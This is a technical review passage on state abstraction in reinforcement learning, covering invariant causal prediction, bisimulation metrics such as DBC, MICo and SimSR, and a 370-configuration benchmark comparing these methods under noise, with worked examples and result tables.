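J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H(C(φ))

J_D is the error in the predicted image, and J_R is the error in predicting reward from the shared code. C is a classifier trained to identify the environment from the shared code, and H is the entropy of its output, which is highest when C cannot distinguish the environments. Training φ to raise this entropy pushes information about each environment into ψ.

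This invariance differs from IRM's, which allows the frequencies of features to vary between environments as long as their relation to the target stays fixed. Suppose oranges make up 70% of the fruit in one set of rooms and 50% in another. The kind of fruit then helps to identify the environment, so the entropy term discourages φ from encoding the kind of fruit, even though the reward term requires it. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection to methods that match the distribution of features across environments.

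The paper also bounds the error of a learned dynamics model in a new environment:

error ≤ δ + 2L · W₁

Here δ bounds the model's error in the original environment, L limits how sharply the dynamics can change with the representation, and W₁ is the distance between the distributions of encoded states in the two environments. If the encoder removes a new background completely and the agent visits the same states, W₁ is zero. If the new background changes the encoded states, the bound weakens. An encoder that keeps only causal variables in training must therefore also recognise them in unfamiliar images.

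### What the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues ran four main experiments. They call their method MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction.

| Task | Training environments | Test | Baselines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict three variables with linear dynamics | 3, with different noise | New fixed values of an irrelevant variable | Regression on all three variables |
| Predict the dynamics of a running cheetah from images | 2 background colours | 2 other background colours | MISA with one environment; one model for the pooled data; IRM |
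| Imitate an expert on the same task | 2 camera angles | A third camera angle | Single-task and multi-task training |
| Learn to swing up a pole with SAC | A false cue at 1 and 2 times a true variable | The cue at 3 times that variable | SAC on the pooled data; IRM |

In the linear task, MISA dropped the irrelevant variable, so changing it caused no error. Ordinary regression gave the variable a small weight, so its error grew without limit as the variable took more extreme values. On the cheetah's new backgrounds, MISA predicted the dynamics better than all three baselines. IRM, which was hard to tune, started with a much larger error that fell slowly. With a new camera angle, MISA's imitation error rose during training, but much more slowly than the baselines' errors.

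Only the pole task involved learning a policy from reward, and its input was a short list of numbers instead of images. The input included the true state with added noise of variance 0.01 and a false cue that was an exact multiple of one state variable, which gave the agent a reason to prefer the cue. MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than either baseline. SAC trained on the pooled data also failed without the added noise.

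The last three experiments used ten runs per method, and the paper plots their results as curves. The baselines had access to data from the same environments, so extra data cannot explain MISA's advantage over pooled training. But in the pole task, MISA also learned to predict dynamics and rewards, which could have helped by itself. Testing a version with those predictions but no invariance term would have separated the two effects.

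### How many environments are enough

A training environment helps only if it changes the misleading relation. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a variable that has the same value in every training environment. An abstraction that includes this variable is valid throughout training but can fail when the variable changes. The table's colour was such a variable in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where it did not change until the test.

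Even when the training environments differ, there may be too few of them for IRM to work. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a classification problem with dₑ environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between environments. When the observations are a linear function of the features, and under mild conditions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than dₑ environments.

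A small example shows why. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let two irrelevant features have averages of 3y and y in environment A, and y and 3y in environment B. Both have noise with variance 1. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has an average of 4y and a variance of 2 in both environments. The same classifier on this sum is therefore optimal in both and is right 99.8% of the time. IRM's criterion does not rule it out, although a third environment could reverse both relations. If that environment were available for training, no combination of the two features would have the same optimal classifier in all three.

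Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for IRM requires about d − r + d/r suitably varied environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation (roughly, how many independent directions it keeps). With d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 environments. They call this result pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues proved that any two different environments are enough for the full version of IRM in one simple family of problems with a single spurious bit. A background in a camera image, however, can vary in far more than two ways.

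### Non-linear models and the practical penalty

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the guarantee in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper applies when both the representation and the classifier are linear. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed how a non-linear model can fail by constructing a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and all the features elsewhere. In high dimensions, its IRM penalty is almost zero, and it matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data. In a test environment far enough from the training data, it behaves like a predictor trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the misleading relations reverse there.

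The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. The construction also depends on a test environment far from the training data. In the fruit rooms, the 80% and 90% environments both contain some oranges in red rooms, so a predictor that gets this combination wrong already has a higher training loss. The objection is therefore stronger for new feature values than for new combinations of familiar ones.

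Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs even without distant data. Their problem has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and a label Y. The first input agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment. The second agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table shows half the mean squared error of each method. "IRM with linear classifier" is the version that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

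| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with linear classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. One predictor passes this check in every environment but relies on the second input more than the predictor from ordinary training does. Adding environments in which the second input agrees with Y more than 72% of the time does not rule out this predictor. All three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so the harm here is misplaced confidence rather than lower accuracy. In reinforcement learning, however, errors in the size of value estimates can change which action looks best.

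The shortcut causes this failure, since full IRM solves the problem. In a version with coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, which is a less severe result than the theory predicts. Limited data cause another problem. When Kamath and colleagues slightly changed the probabilities in three environments, as random sampling would, only the useless prediction of 0 satisfied the strict linear constraint. A moderate λ avoids this, but there is no principled way to choose it. The problem could be worse for an agent, whose data also change as its policy improves.

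### Is ordinary training good enough?

Two of IRM's creators, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), later published one of the strongest practical challenges to such methods, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a test bed with seven image data sets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing a model's settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods across all the data sets. They argue that an algorithm for changed environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Kamath and colleagues identified the lack of such a rule as a weakness in the coloured-digit experiment.

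Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested why ordinary training does well on photographs. People label images by looking at them, so the relation between image and label is usually stable. If the right features also predict the label perfectly, reducing the training error to zero across many environments can produce an invariant rule. Invariance methods help more when a misleading feature predicts better than the real cause, as colour predicts better than shape when a quarter of the digit labels are wrong.

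A Block MDP resembles the easier case, because every observation contains enough information to identify the state. With enough varied data, ordinary training could learn to ignore a background. Two environments may be too few, judging by Zhang and colleagues' pole task, where SAC failed even with a noise-free state. Simulators can often supply many environments, but it is unclear whether MISA would then keep its advantage over well-tuned ordinary training. DomainBed doesn't resolve this, because it tests classifiers, not agents.

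### Causal state abstraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often learn the causal relations between variables directly, instead of comparing labelled environments. One influential example, *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), learns a graph of which variables affect which others at the next step. It was tested on a simulated robot arm and on objects whose colours influence one another. Wang reports in a 2026 talk, *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*, that the resulting abstractions improve learning speed and generalisation. The rule for choosing variables, as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, is to keep the causes of reward and their ancestors.

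Suau uses invariance differently, requiring a causal state representation to remain valid whatever policy the agent follows, so that different policies serve as different environments. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses hidden factors that affect both past and current actions and so create a misleading link between state and action. Its algorithm, DoSAC, modifies SAC to estimate which action would follow if someone set the state independently of those factors. Without such factors, DoSAC reduces to ordinary SAC.

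*Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* extended the Block MDP framework to agents that receive a different goal in each episode. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a hidden confounder, a factor that influences both the current state and the goal. In its example, a robot learns to lift a cube and then has to lift an object of another shape. The shape affects both what the robot observes and what the goal looks like, so the policy can learn a link between them that no longer holds for the new object.

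If the confounder h were observable, the standard correction would be to average over its values:

P(a | do(s), g) = Σₕ P(a | s, g, h) P(h)

This uses the overall frequency of each h instead of its frequency in state s, which removes the misleading link. DSAP (deconfounded state abstraction for policy learning) uses a learned causal graph G in place of the hidden factor. It fits the graph to recorded transitions, with a penalty that favours few connections. A network F then uses the graph to filter the state, and DSAP averages the result over K sampled graphs:

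s_ab = (1/K) Σₖ F(s, Gₖ)

The policy receives this abstract state, the graph and the goal. If the robot cannot move a black block and the block affects nothing else, the graph should not connect the block to the other variables, so F can leave the block out.

Wang and colleagues prove that the correct graph is identifiable if the agent observes all the state variables and actions and the data meet standard causal assumptions. They report significantly better generalisation than existing methods on several benchmarks, including simulated robot lifting, wiping and stacking. The correction works only to the extent that the graph reflects the hidden factor. If cubes and other shapes have the same graph, every sample Gₖ is the same and averaging over the samples corrects nothing. Any gain would then come from filtering out irrelevant variables, as in earlier causal abstractions.

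In *CATAL*, Cong, Yu and Lan (2026) apply a related idea to agents that learn from recorded data on many tasks. They aim for each coordinate of the task representation to correspond to one causal factor, and they report better results than earlier methods on both familiar and unfamiliar simulated robot tasks.

DSAP and the causal-graph methods in Wang's talk still assume that someone has divided the state into meaningful variables. For images, the talk describes FLAM, which looks for parts of a scene that move independently and assigns each one its own inferred action. In a simple game, it can separate several agents so that changing one agent's action doesn't affect the others. But when two agents act alike and the model has few factors available, FLAM merges the agents into one.

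## Deep Bisimulation for Control: grouping states by reward and future behaviour

Invariant causal prediction needs training data from several environments. With only one environment, a method can instead use reward to decide which observations to treat alike. If two images lead to the same rewards now and later, whatever the agent does, their differences are irrelevant to the task, so an encoder can map both to the same vector. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) built Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) on this idea in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*.

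### The bisimulation relation

Bisimulation comes from the study of concurrent processes, where two states are equivalent if each can match every move of the other. In an MDP, a bisimulation relation sorts states into groups. Any two states sᵢ and sⱼ in the same group must satisfy, for every action a and every group G,

R(sᵢ,a) = R(sⱼ,a) and P(G|sᵢ,a) = P(G|sⱼ,a)

Two states in the same group have the same reward and the same chance of leading into each group. They may lead to different members of a group, so a changing background doesn't separate them. Putting every state in its own group also satisfies the definition, so the useful grouping is the coarsest one. An algorithm can find it by starting with all states in one group and splitting any group whose members differ in reward or in their chances of leading into each group.

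This relation is fragile because it requires exact equality. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) gives an example with two states that give no reward but sometimes lead to a third. If the third state also gives no reward, all three belong in the same group. If it gives even a tiny reward, the first two belong in the same group only if they reach it with exactly the same probability. An agent that estimated these probabilities as 0.50 and 0.51 would have to separate two states of almost equal value.

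### From a relation to a distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric:

d(s,s') = maxₐ ( c_R |r(s,a) − r(s',a)| + c_T W( P(·|s,a), P(·|s',a) ) )

W is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich or earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, where d(u,v) is the distance between states u and v. The weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1. Later papers usually set c_T = c and c_R = 1 − c.

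Because d appears on both sides, we compute it in rounds, starting with a distance of 0 between all states. Suppose state A always gives a reward of 1 and state B always gives a reward of 0. The agent stays in whichever state it starts in, while the light outside changes between day and night at random. Let c be 0.9. In the first round, the distance between A and B is 0.1, from the difference in reward alone. The second round gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the third gives 0.271. The distance approaches 1, the solution of d = 0.1 + 0.9d.

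"A by day" and "A by night" give the same reward, so their distance is 0 after the first round. In later rounds, moving probability from one to the other adds nothing to the distance, so it stays at 0. This holds even if days tend to follow days, so the metric can ignore a background that has patterns over time.

A third state, C, gives a reward of 0 but leads directly to A. Its distance from B is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while its distance from A is 0.1. B and C give the same immediate reward, but the metric separates them because their future rewards differ.

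Ferns and colleagues also proved that states close together under the metric have similar optimal values V*:

c_R |V*(s) − V*(s')| ≤ d(s,s')

This holds if the discount factor γ is no larger than c_T. In the example with γ = 0.9, A has value 10 and B has value 0, so the left side is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which equals the distance between them.

### What happens without informative rewards

If every reward in the collected data is zero, the first round gives a distance of 0 between all states, and later rounds leave it at 0. An encoder that maps every image to the same point then fits the metric perfectly. An agent that never reaches the exit of a maze, where the only reward is, would learn nothing about the maze from this objective. DARLA's encoder could learn from frames without rewards, but a bisimulation encoder needs experience labelled with rewards that vary.

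Varied rewards are still not enough to solve the fruit rooms. The encoder only has to place "orange in blue" far from "apple in red", and it can do so by using the wall colour. The metric determines how far apart two observations should be, but not which pixels should account for the distance.

### How DBC trains its encoder

The metric takes a lot of computation even with a short list of states and known probabilities. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) estimate in *MICo* that the computation needed in practice grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states require about 100,000 times as much work. DBC instead trains an encoder so that the distance between two codes approximates the bisimulation distance between the states. It uses the on-policy version of the metric, which drops the maximum over actions and depends only on what the current policy would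 do.

Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent encodes a stack of recent frames, acts, and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. It draws a batch of 128 stored steps and shuffles a copy of the batch, which gives each step i a random partner j.
3. SAC, the algorithm from the robot-finger study, updates the policy and the value estimates.
4. The encoder φ takes a gradient step to reduce the bisimulation loss.
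5. A dynamics model, which predicts the next code from the current code and action, takes a step towards the code of the real next observation.

The bisimulation loss for a pair is

J(φ) = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂( P̂(·|z̄ᵢ,aᵢ), P̂(·|z̄ⱼ,aⱼ) ) )²

Here z = φ(s) is the code, P̂ is the dynamics model, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The bar marks codes held constant when computing the gradient, so training moves the current codes towards the target without changing the target.

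The dynamics model outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Zhang and colleagues chose this form because the Wasserstein distance of order 2 between two Gaussians has a simple formula:

W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖₂² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖_F²

The last term is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrix square roots. Suppose the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, the predicted means differ by 0.3 in one coordinate and 0.4 in another, and the covariances are equal. Then W₂ is 0.5, and with γ = 0.99 the codes should be 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.695 apart. If they are currently 1 apart, the update pulls them together.

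DBC has no decoder, so the encoder does not need to keep enough detail to reconstruct the background. Encoding the background would increase the loss, because it would add distance between codes that should be close together according to the target.

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the Gaussian assumption as a limitation of DBC. If a car ahead will turn either left or right, for example, a single Gaussian centres its prediction on a car going straight ahead. Both the bisimulation loss and gradients from SAC's value estimates shape the encoder, so a good result for DBC doesn't show by itself how much the metric contributed.

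### The guarantees and their assumptions

Zhang and colleagues extend the value bound to groups of states. Suppose we group states that lie within a small distance ε of one another under the exact metric, and then solve the smaller problem. The optimal values in the two problems satisfy

|V*(s) − V*(φ(s))| ≤ 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

If the encoder's distances are wrong by at most L across all pairs of states, including states the agent has never visited, the numerator becomes 2ε + 2L. The result also requires c ≥ γ. The bound is loose at common settings. With γ and c both at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 100, yet an ε of 0.001 allows an error of 20.

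They also prove that the on-policy metric converges to the metric of the best policy, provided the policy improves continuously. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, consider this assumption too strong. The policy acts on the encoder's output, so a bad encoder can prevent the improvement that the proof assumes.

If the state consists of separate variables that affect each other only from one step to the next, states that differ only in variables that are not causal ancestors of the reward have a bisimulation distance of 0. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the representation will be robust to spurious correlations. The proof assumes that the environment is a Block MDP and that the encoder reproduces the metric exactly, even for combinations of variable values missing from the training data.

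The paper also concludes that the representation will work for any new reward that depends on some or all of the original reward's causal ancestors. A representation learned for walking should then work for running, but not for picking up objects, which the encoder would have ignored. This claim is too strong even for a perfect encoder. Suppose the state is a variable x that is −1, 0 or 1 and never changes, and the reward is |x|. The states −1 and 1 are at distance 0, so the encoder merges them. A new task with reward x depends on the same variable, but the encoder has discarded its sign.

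### Dots, videos and new rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine DeepMind Control tasks, with ten runs per method. They compared it with SLAC, which learns by reconstructing images, and DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and future codes. Two other agents used DBC's architecture but replaced its bisimulation loss, one with a reconstruction loss and the other with a contrastive loss, which trains codes to distinguish the true future from alternatives.

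With plain backgrounds, SLAC generally did best. The researchers then added coloured dots that drifted behind the robot like gas particles. DBC's performance held steady, while that of the other methods began to decline. When real videos replaced the dots, DBC did substantially better than the rest. To check what the encoder ignored, the researchers averaged ten images with similar encodings. In the average image, the robot was sharp and the background was blurred.

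The two agents with the same architecture show that the choice of loss mattered, but neither learned simply by predicting rewards and next codes. An agent that did would have been a closer test of the metric. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) later tested such an agent with distracting backgrounds and found that it outperformed DBC.

Two experiments tested transfer. In the first, an agent trained with moving dots in the background was tested on video backgrounds without further training. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an agent trained on videos and concluded that DBC had learned to ignore the background whatever it contained. This is evidence about a diversity shift, because the videos are new to the agent but neither the dots nor the videos predict the right action.

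In the second, they froze an encoder trained on walking and used it to train new policies for standing and running. These policies learned successfully. This supports the claim about related rewards, but in a favourable case, because all three tasks depend on the posture and movement of the same body.

### Driving on a simulated highway

The most realistic test used CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent drove among 20 other vehicles under changing clouds, shadows and sunlight, and received images from five cameras covering 300 degrees. Its reward was the distance travelled along the highway in metres, minus penalties for steering and collisions. The results are averages over 100 episodes, with three training runs per method.

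| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC drove 45% further than SAC, which learned directly from the images, and 68% further than DeepMDP, but its crashes were 37% more intense than DeepMDP's. The reward function may partly explain this, because it subtracts only 0.0001 per newton-second of impact. If the table uses the same unit, a crash of average intensity reduced DBC's reward by 0.27, the amount it earned by driving 27 centimetres. A crash can also prevent later progress, but if a hard crash and a mild one both stop the car, the metric should barely separate them. A bisimulation encoder can therefore discard details that the designer cares about if the reward doesn't adequately reflect them.

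Three training runs are few for a comparison like this. The experiment also had no type of weather or stretch of road reserved for testing, so it measures learning in a cluttered scene more than transfer to a new one.

### Codes that grow without limit or shrink to a point

DBC's target depends on its own predictions, which can make training unstable. Suppose γ is 0.99 and errors in the dynamics model stretch the distance between two codes by 2%. Each round of training then multiplies the old distance by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, and adds the difference in reward, so the distance keeps growing. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding explosion and observed it in a version of CartPole with rare rewards, where DBC diverged.

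Their remedy uses a property of the true metric, which can never exceed

c_R (R_max − R_min) / (1 − c_T)

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. In DBC's loss, c_R is 1 and c_T is γ, so with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 the limit is 100. They confine all codes, including predicted ones, to a ball with this diameter by scaling down any vector that falls outside it. A smaller c_T also helps, because at 0.5 the model would have to double the distances before they grew without limit. The metric then gives less weight to distant rewards, but Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong still obtained surprisingly strong results with c_T below γ.

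Rare rewards also cause the opposite problem. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance between randomly chosen states is c_R / (1 − c_T) times their average difference in reward. Suppose one step in 1,000 gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The average difference in reward between two random steps is then about 0.002, so the average distance is 0.2 on a scale that goes up to 100. If there is no reward at all, all the codes collapse to a point.

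To counter collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the agent a bonus for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly, which makes rewards more varied and encourages exploration. They also train a network to infer the agent's action from two successive codes, so that the encoder keeps information about what the agent can control even when rewards are uninformative.

This version of CartPole gave reward only within 1% of the usual range of pole angles. Limiting the size of the codes was enough for DBC to match SAC. When random numbers were added to the input, SAC failed too, but the limit and the exploration bonus together still solved the task. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, no method succeeded without the bonus, and DBC with the bonus but no limit remained unstable.

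Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also tested two DeepMind Control tasks with and without background videos, using five runs per method. The full method did much better than DBC in all four cases. It learned slightly faster than SAC with videos and performed about the same without them. This is strong evidence that the changes repair DBC, but only modest evidence that the repaired metric improves on ordinary training. They also warn that discarding information that seems irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

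### MICo and SimSR: cheaper distances

Castro and colleagues simplified the metric by removing the search for the cheapest way to match two distributions. Their distance, MICo (matching under independent couplings), draws a next state for each of the two states independently:

U(x,y) = |rₓ − r_y| + γ E[ U(x',y') ]

An agent can estimate this from pairs of stored steps, without a dynamics model or a Gaussian assumption. For a table of states, the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of states instead of the fifth.

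The drawback is that a state can have a positive distance from itself. Take a state F that gives no reward and leads to A or B with equal probability. With γ = 0.9 and an unscaled reward term, A and B are 10 apart. Two independent transitions from F lead to different states half the time, so U(F,F) = 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 4.5. Random changes between day and night don't have this effect because they don't alter any reward. MICo encodes a state's distance from itself in the length of its code, and the remaining difference between two states in the angle between their codes.

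Adding MICo to five existing agents improved their overall scores on 60 Atari games. On twelve DeepMind Control tasks, SAC with MICo did best. Replacing DBC's loss with MICo's made DBC perform about as well as SAC, which implies that the original loss had been lowering DBC's performance. These experiments tested agents on the games and tasks they were trained on, not on transfer to a changed background.

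Zang, Li and Wang (2021) went further in *SimSR* by giving every code a length of 1 and measuring only the angle:

d(x,y) = 1 − cos( φ(x), φ(y) )

The codes therefore cannot grow without bound, and every code is at distance 0 from itself. SimSR also learns from all pairs in a batch, whereas DBC's shuffling compares each observation with at most two others. One version of SimSR draws next states from stored experience, and another draws them from a learned dynamics model.

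Zang and colleagues prove that their update rule has the same solution as MICo's, but a neural network with unit-length codes can't always represent that solution. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, but A and B should be 10 apart. It also can't give F the required distance of 4.5 from itself. SimSR is therefore better understood as a stable approximation of it. In their own tests on three tasks with video backgrounds, SimSR outperformed DBC, MICo and CURL, the contrastive method also used in the TED experiments. An encoder trained on walking performed nearly as well on standing and running as encoders trained for those tasks.

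Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They added MICo and SimSR to DrQ-v2, a strong agent that trains on shifted images, and with plain backgrounds each addition lowered the score on seven of nine tasks. They attribute part of the problem to averaging rewards over the policy's actions before comparing states. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and a different action does so in the second, while the policy picks the rewarded action half the time in each. Both states have an average reward of 0.5, so if they lead to the same future, the on-policy metric puts them at distance 0. The encoder may then merge two states in which the agent should act differently.

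The revision compares individual state-action pairs and learns how much weight to give present rewards relative to future differences. With these changes, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight of the nine tasks and SimSR beat it on all nine. The bisimulation results are averages of only three runs. The tests again used plain backgrounds, so they show better learning but not greater robustness.

Researchers are still developing both the bisimulation metric and the original relation. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) applies the metric to exploration. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a world model towards the relation without learning a distance.

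## The 370-configuration test of bisimulation-based methods

Other losses also shape DBC's encoder, so a good return does not show how much the learned distances contributed. Earlier papers had credited the distances without testing them on their own, so Luo and colleagues designed a study to separate their effect from that of the other losses.

### Seven agents and many kinds of noise

The study covers five methods that learn distances: DBC, MICo, SimSR, DBC-normed and RAP. DBC-normed adds to DBC the limit on the size of the codes that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proposed, but not their exploration bonus or their network for inferring actions. RAP, which Chen and Pan introduced in 2022, corrects the reward difference for randomness in the policy. Suppose two images show the same state, and the policy's random choice of action earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two sampled rewards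 then differ by 0.5 on average, so DBC's loss would push the images' codes apart. RAP takes the average squared difference, 0.5, and subtracts the variances of the two rewards, 0.25 each, which leaves 0.

All five methods build on SAC. The researchers compared them with plain SAC and with DeepMDP, which learns no distances. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, and the 370 combinations of task and noise break down as follows:

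- 200 give the agent the robot's physical state as a list of numbers, with random numbers appended (20 tasks, 10 kinds of noise).
- 30 do the same but mix the state and the noise together with a random matrix (6 tasks, 5 noise levels).
- 84 use images, with the same kind of background in training and testing (14 tasks, 6 backgrounds).
- 56 use images and test the agent on backgrounds it has never seen (14 tasks, 4 kinds).

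The researchers trained each agent 12 times on each state-based configuration and 5 times on each image-based one, and scored it after about 2 million steps. In the image-based tasks, the background fills 93% to 99.7% of the picture. The background never predicts reward, so the study tests independent nuisance factors rather than misleading correlations like those in the fruit rooms.

### Self-prediction and DeepMDP

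DeepMDP adds two losses to SAC:

reward prediction: ( R̂(z,a) − r )²

self-prediction: −log P̂( z̄′ | z, a )

Here z is the code of the current observation, a is the action and r is the reward. R̂ and P̂ are learned models, and z̄′ is the code of the next observation, held constant when computing the gradient. Self-prediction therefore trains the encoder to produce a code from which P̂ can predict the next code.

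Noise that changes at random doesn't help with this prediction, so keeping it in the codes doesn't lower the loss. It also does harm when it mixes with useful information. If a coordinate holds position plus noise, the model has to predict the next position from a blurred value. Video frames, however, come in order. If the codes contain the current frame, it helps to predict the next one, so keeping it can lower the loss.

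The two losses correspond to the two conditions of the bisimulation relation, which are that the code should determine the reward and the probabilities of the next code. DBC, DBC-normed and RAP use both losses alongside their distances, SimSR uses only self-prediction, and MICo uses neither. An advantage of DBC over SAC could therefore come from these losses rather than its distance, so DeepMDP is the more informative baseline.

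### Measuring what an encoder ignores

To measure noise removal directly, Luo and colleagues defined the denoising factor:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average distance between the codes of two observations that share the same task-relevant state but have different noise. Neg is the average distance between the codes of two observations drawn at random. If Neg is 4 and Pos is 1, DF is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. An encoder that ignores the noise completely scores 1, and one that encodes only independent noise scores about 0. The researchers drew 16 comparisons of each kind for every observation, which is easy because a simulator can render the same pose against many backgrounds.

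A high DF does not guarantee a useful representation. An encoder that kept a cart's position but discarded its pole's angle would also score 1, although no policy could balance the pole from that encoder's output. The score also depends on which states the policy visits, so a difference between two agents' scores may reflect their behaviour as well as their encoders.

### Returns under each kind of noise

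The table shows the study's per-task returns averaged over all 20 state-based or all 14 image-based tasks. The state-based columns are for tasks with 32 added random numbers, which have a standard deviation of 0.2 or 8. These agents were tested on the kind of noise they had trained with.

| Method | State, weak noise | State, strong noise | Plain image | Grey video | Colour video | Pixel noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
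| SimSR | 834 | 843 | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |
| RAP | 572 | 469 | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| MICo | 618 | 552 | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| DBC-normed | 658 | 642 | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| DBC | 429 | 304 | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DeepMDP | 664 | 506 | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| SAC | 683 | 502 | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |

SimSR clearly performed best on the state-based tasks, and its performance did not drop when the noise became forty times as strong. DBC came last in every column. Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in papers on these methods, reduced plain SAC's return by only 3% and DeepMDP's by 5%. They reduced DBC's return by 44%, even though DBC is designed to ignore backgrounds.

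Independent Gaussian noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting on average. Luo and colleagues were surprised by this because an earlier study of Atari games had found videos harder than Gaussian noise.

RAP did best overall on images, but this is weak evidence about the value of learned distances. RAP measures the distance between two codes by their lengths plus β times the angle between them. The study kept RAP's published setting for β, one millionth, which Luo and colleagues note almost disables metric learning. RAP's encoder also outputs 100 numbers, while most of the others output 50. With grey video, RAP leads only because of one reaching task, where it scored 972 and the next best method scored 314. Without that task, MICo would average 747 and RAP 707.

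Each image task had only five runs, so the ranking of the middle methods is uncertain. For example, RAP's return of 450 on one grey-video task has a 95% confidence interval of ±372. The gap between DBC and the two baselines is much harder to attribute to chance because it appears in every setting.

### Layer normalisation closes the gap to SimSR

SimSR's lead on state-based tasks could have come from its distances or from scaling every code to length 1, because SAC, DeepMDP, DBC, MICo and RAP did not normalise their codes on those tasks. The image encoders in the study already normalised theirs in some way.

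Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a code's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(z) = α · (z − mean(z)) / √(var(z) + ε) + β

where α and β are learned for each coordinate (this β is unrelated to RAP's) and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Before the learned adjustment, the codes (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The learned scale lets layer normalisation represent larger distances than unit-length codes can.

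The researchers added this step to all seven agents on six state-based tasks with strong noise. These are the average returns over the six tasks:

| Method | Original encoder | With layer normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |

Normalisation improved DeepMDP most. On a task where a robot finger must turn an object to a target angle, it raised DeepMDP's return from 168 to 926, while DBC's stayed below 100. Normalisation helped in most cases, but it lowered SAC's return on the running-walker task from 635 to 535.

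DeepMDP with normalised representations matched SimSR without learning any distances. When the researchers removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, it performed much worse on the noisy tasks. SimSR's success therefore seems to come mostly from combining self-prediction with normalisation.

The random-matrix tests are harder because every input number mixes state and noise, so an encoder can't just ignore the noisy inputs. Inverting the matrix would still recover the state exactly. All seven agents lost much of their return as this noise grew, even with layer normalisation, but DeepMDP and SimSR performed relatively well.

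### An encoder trained by distances alone

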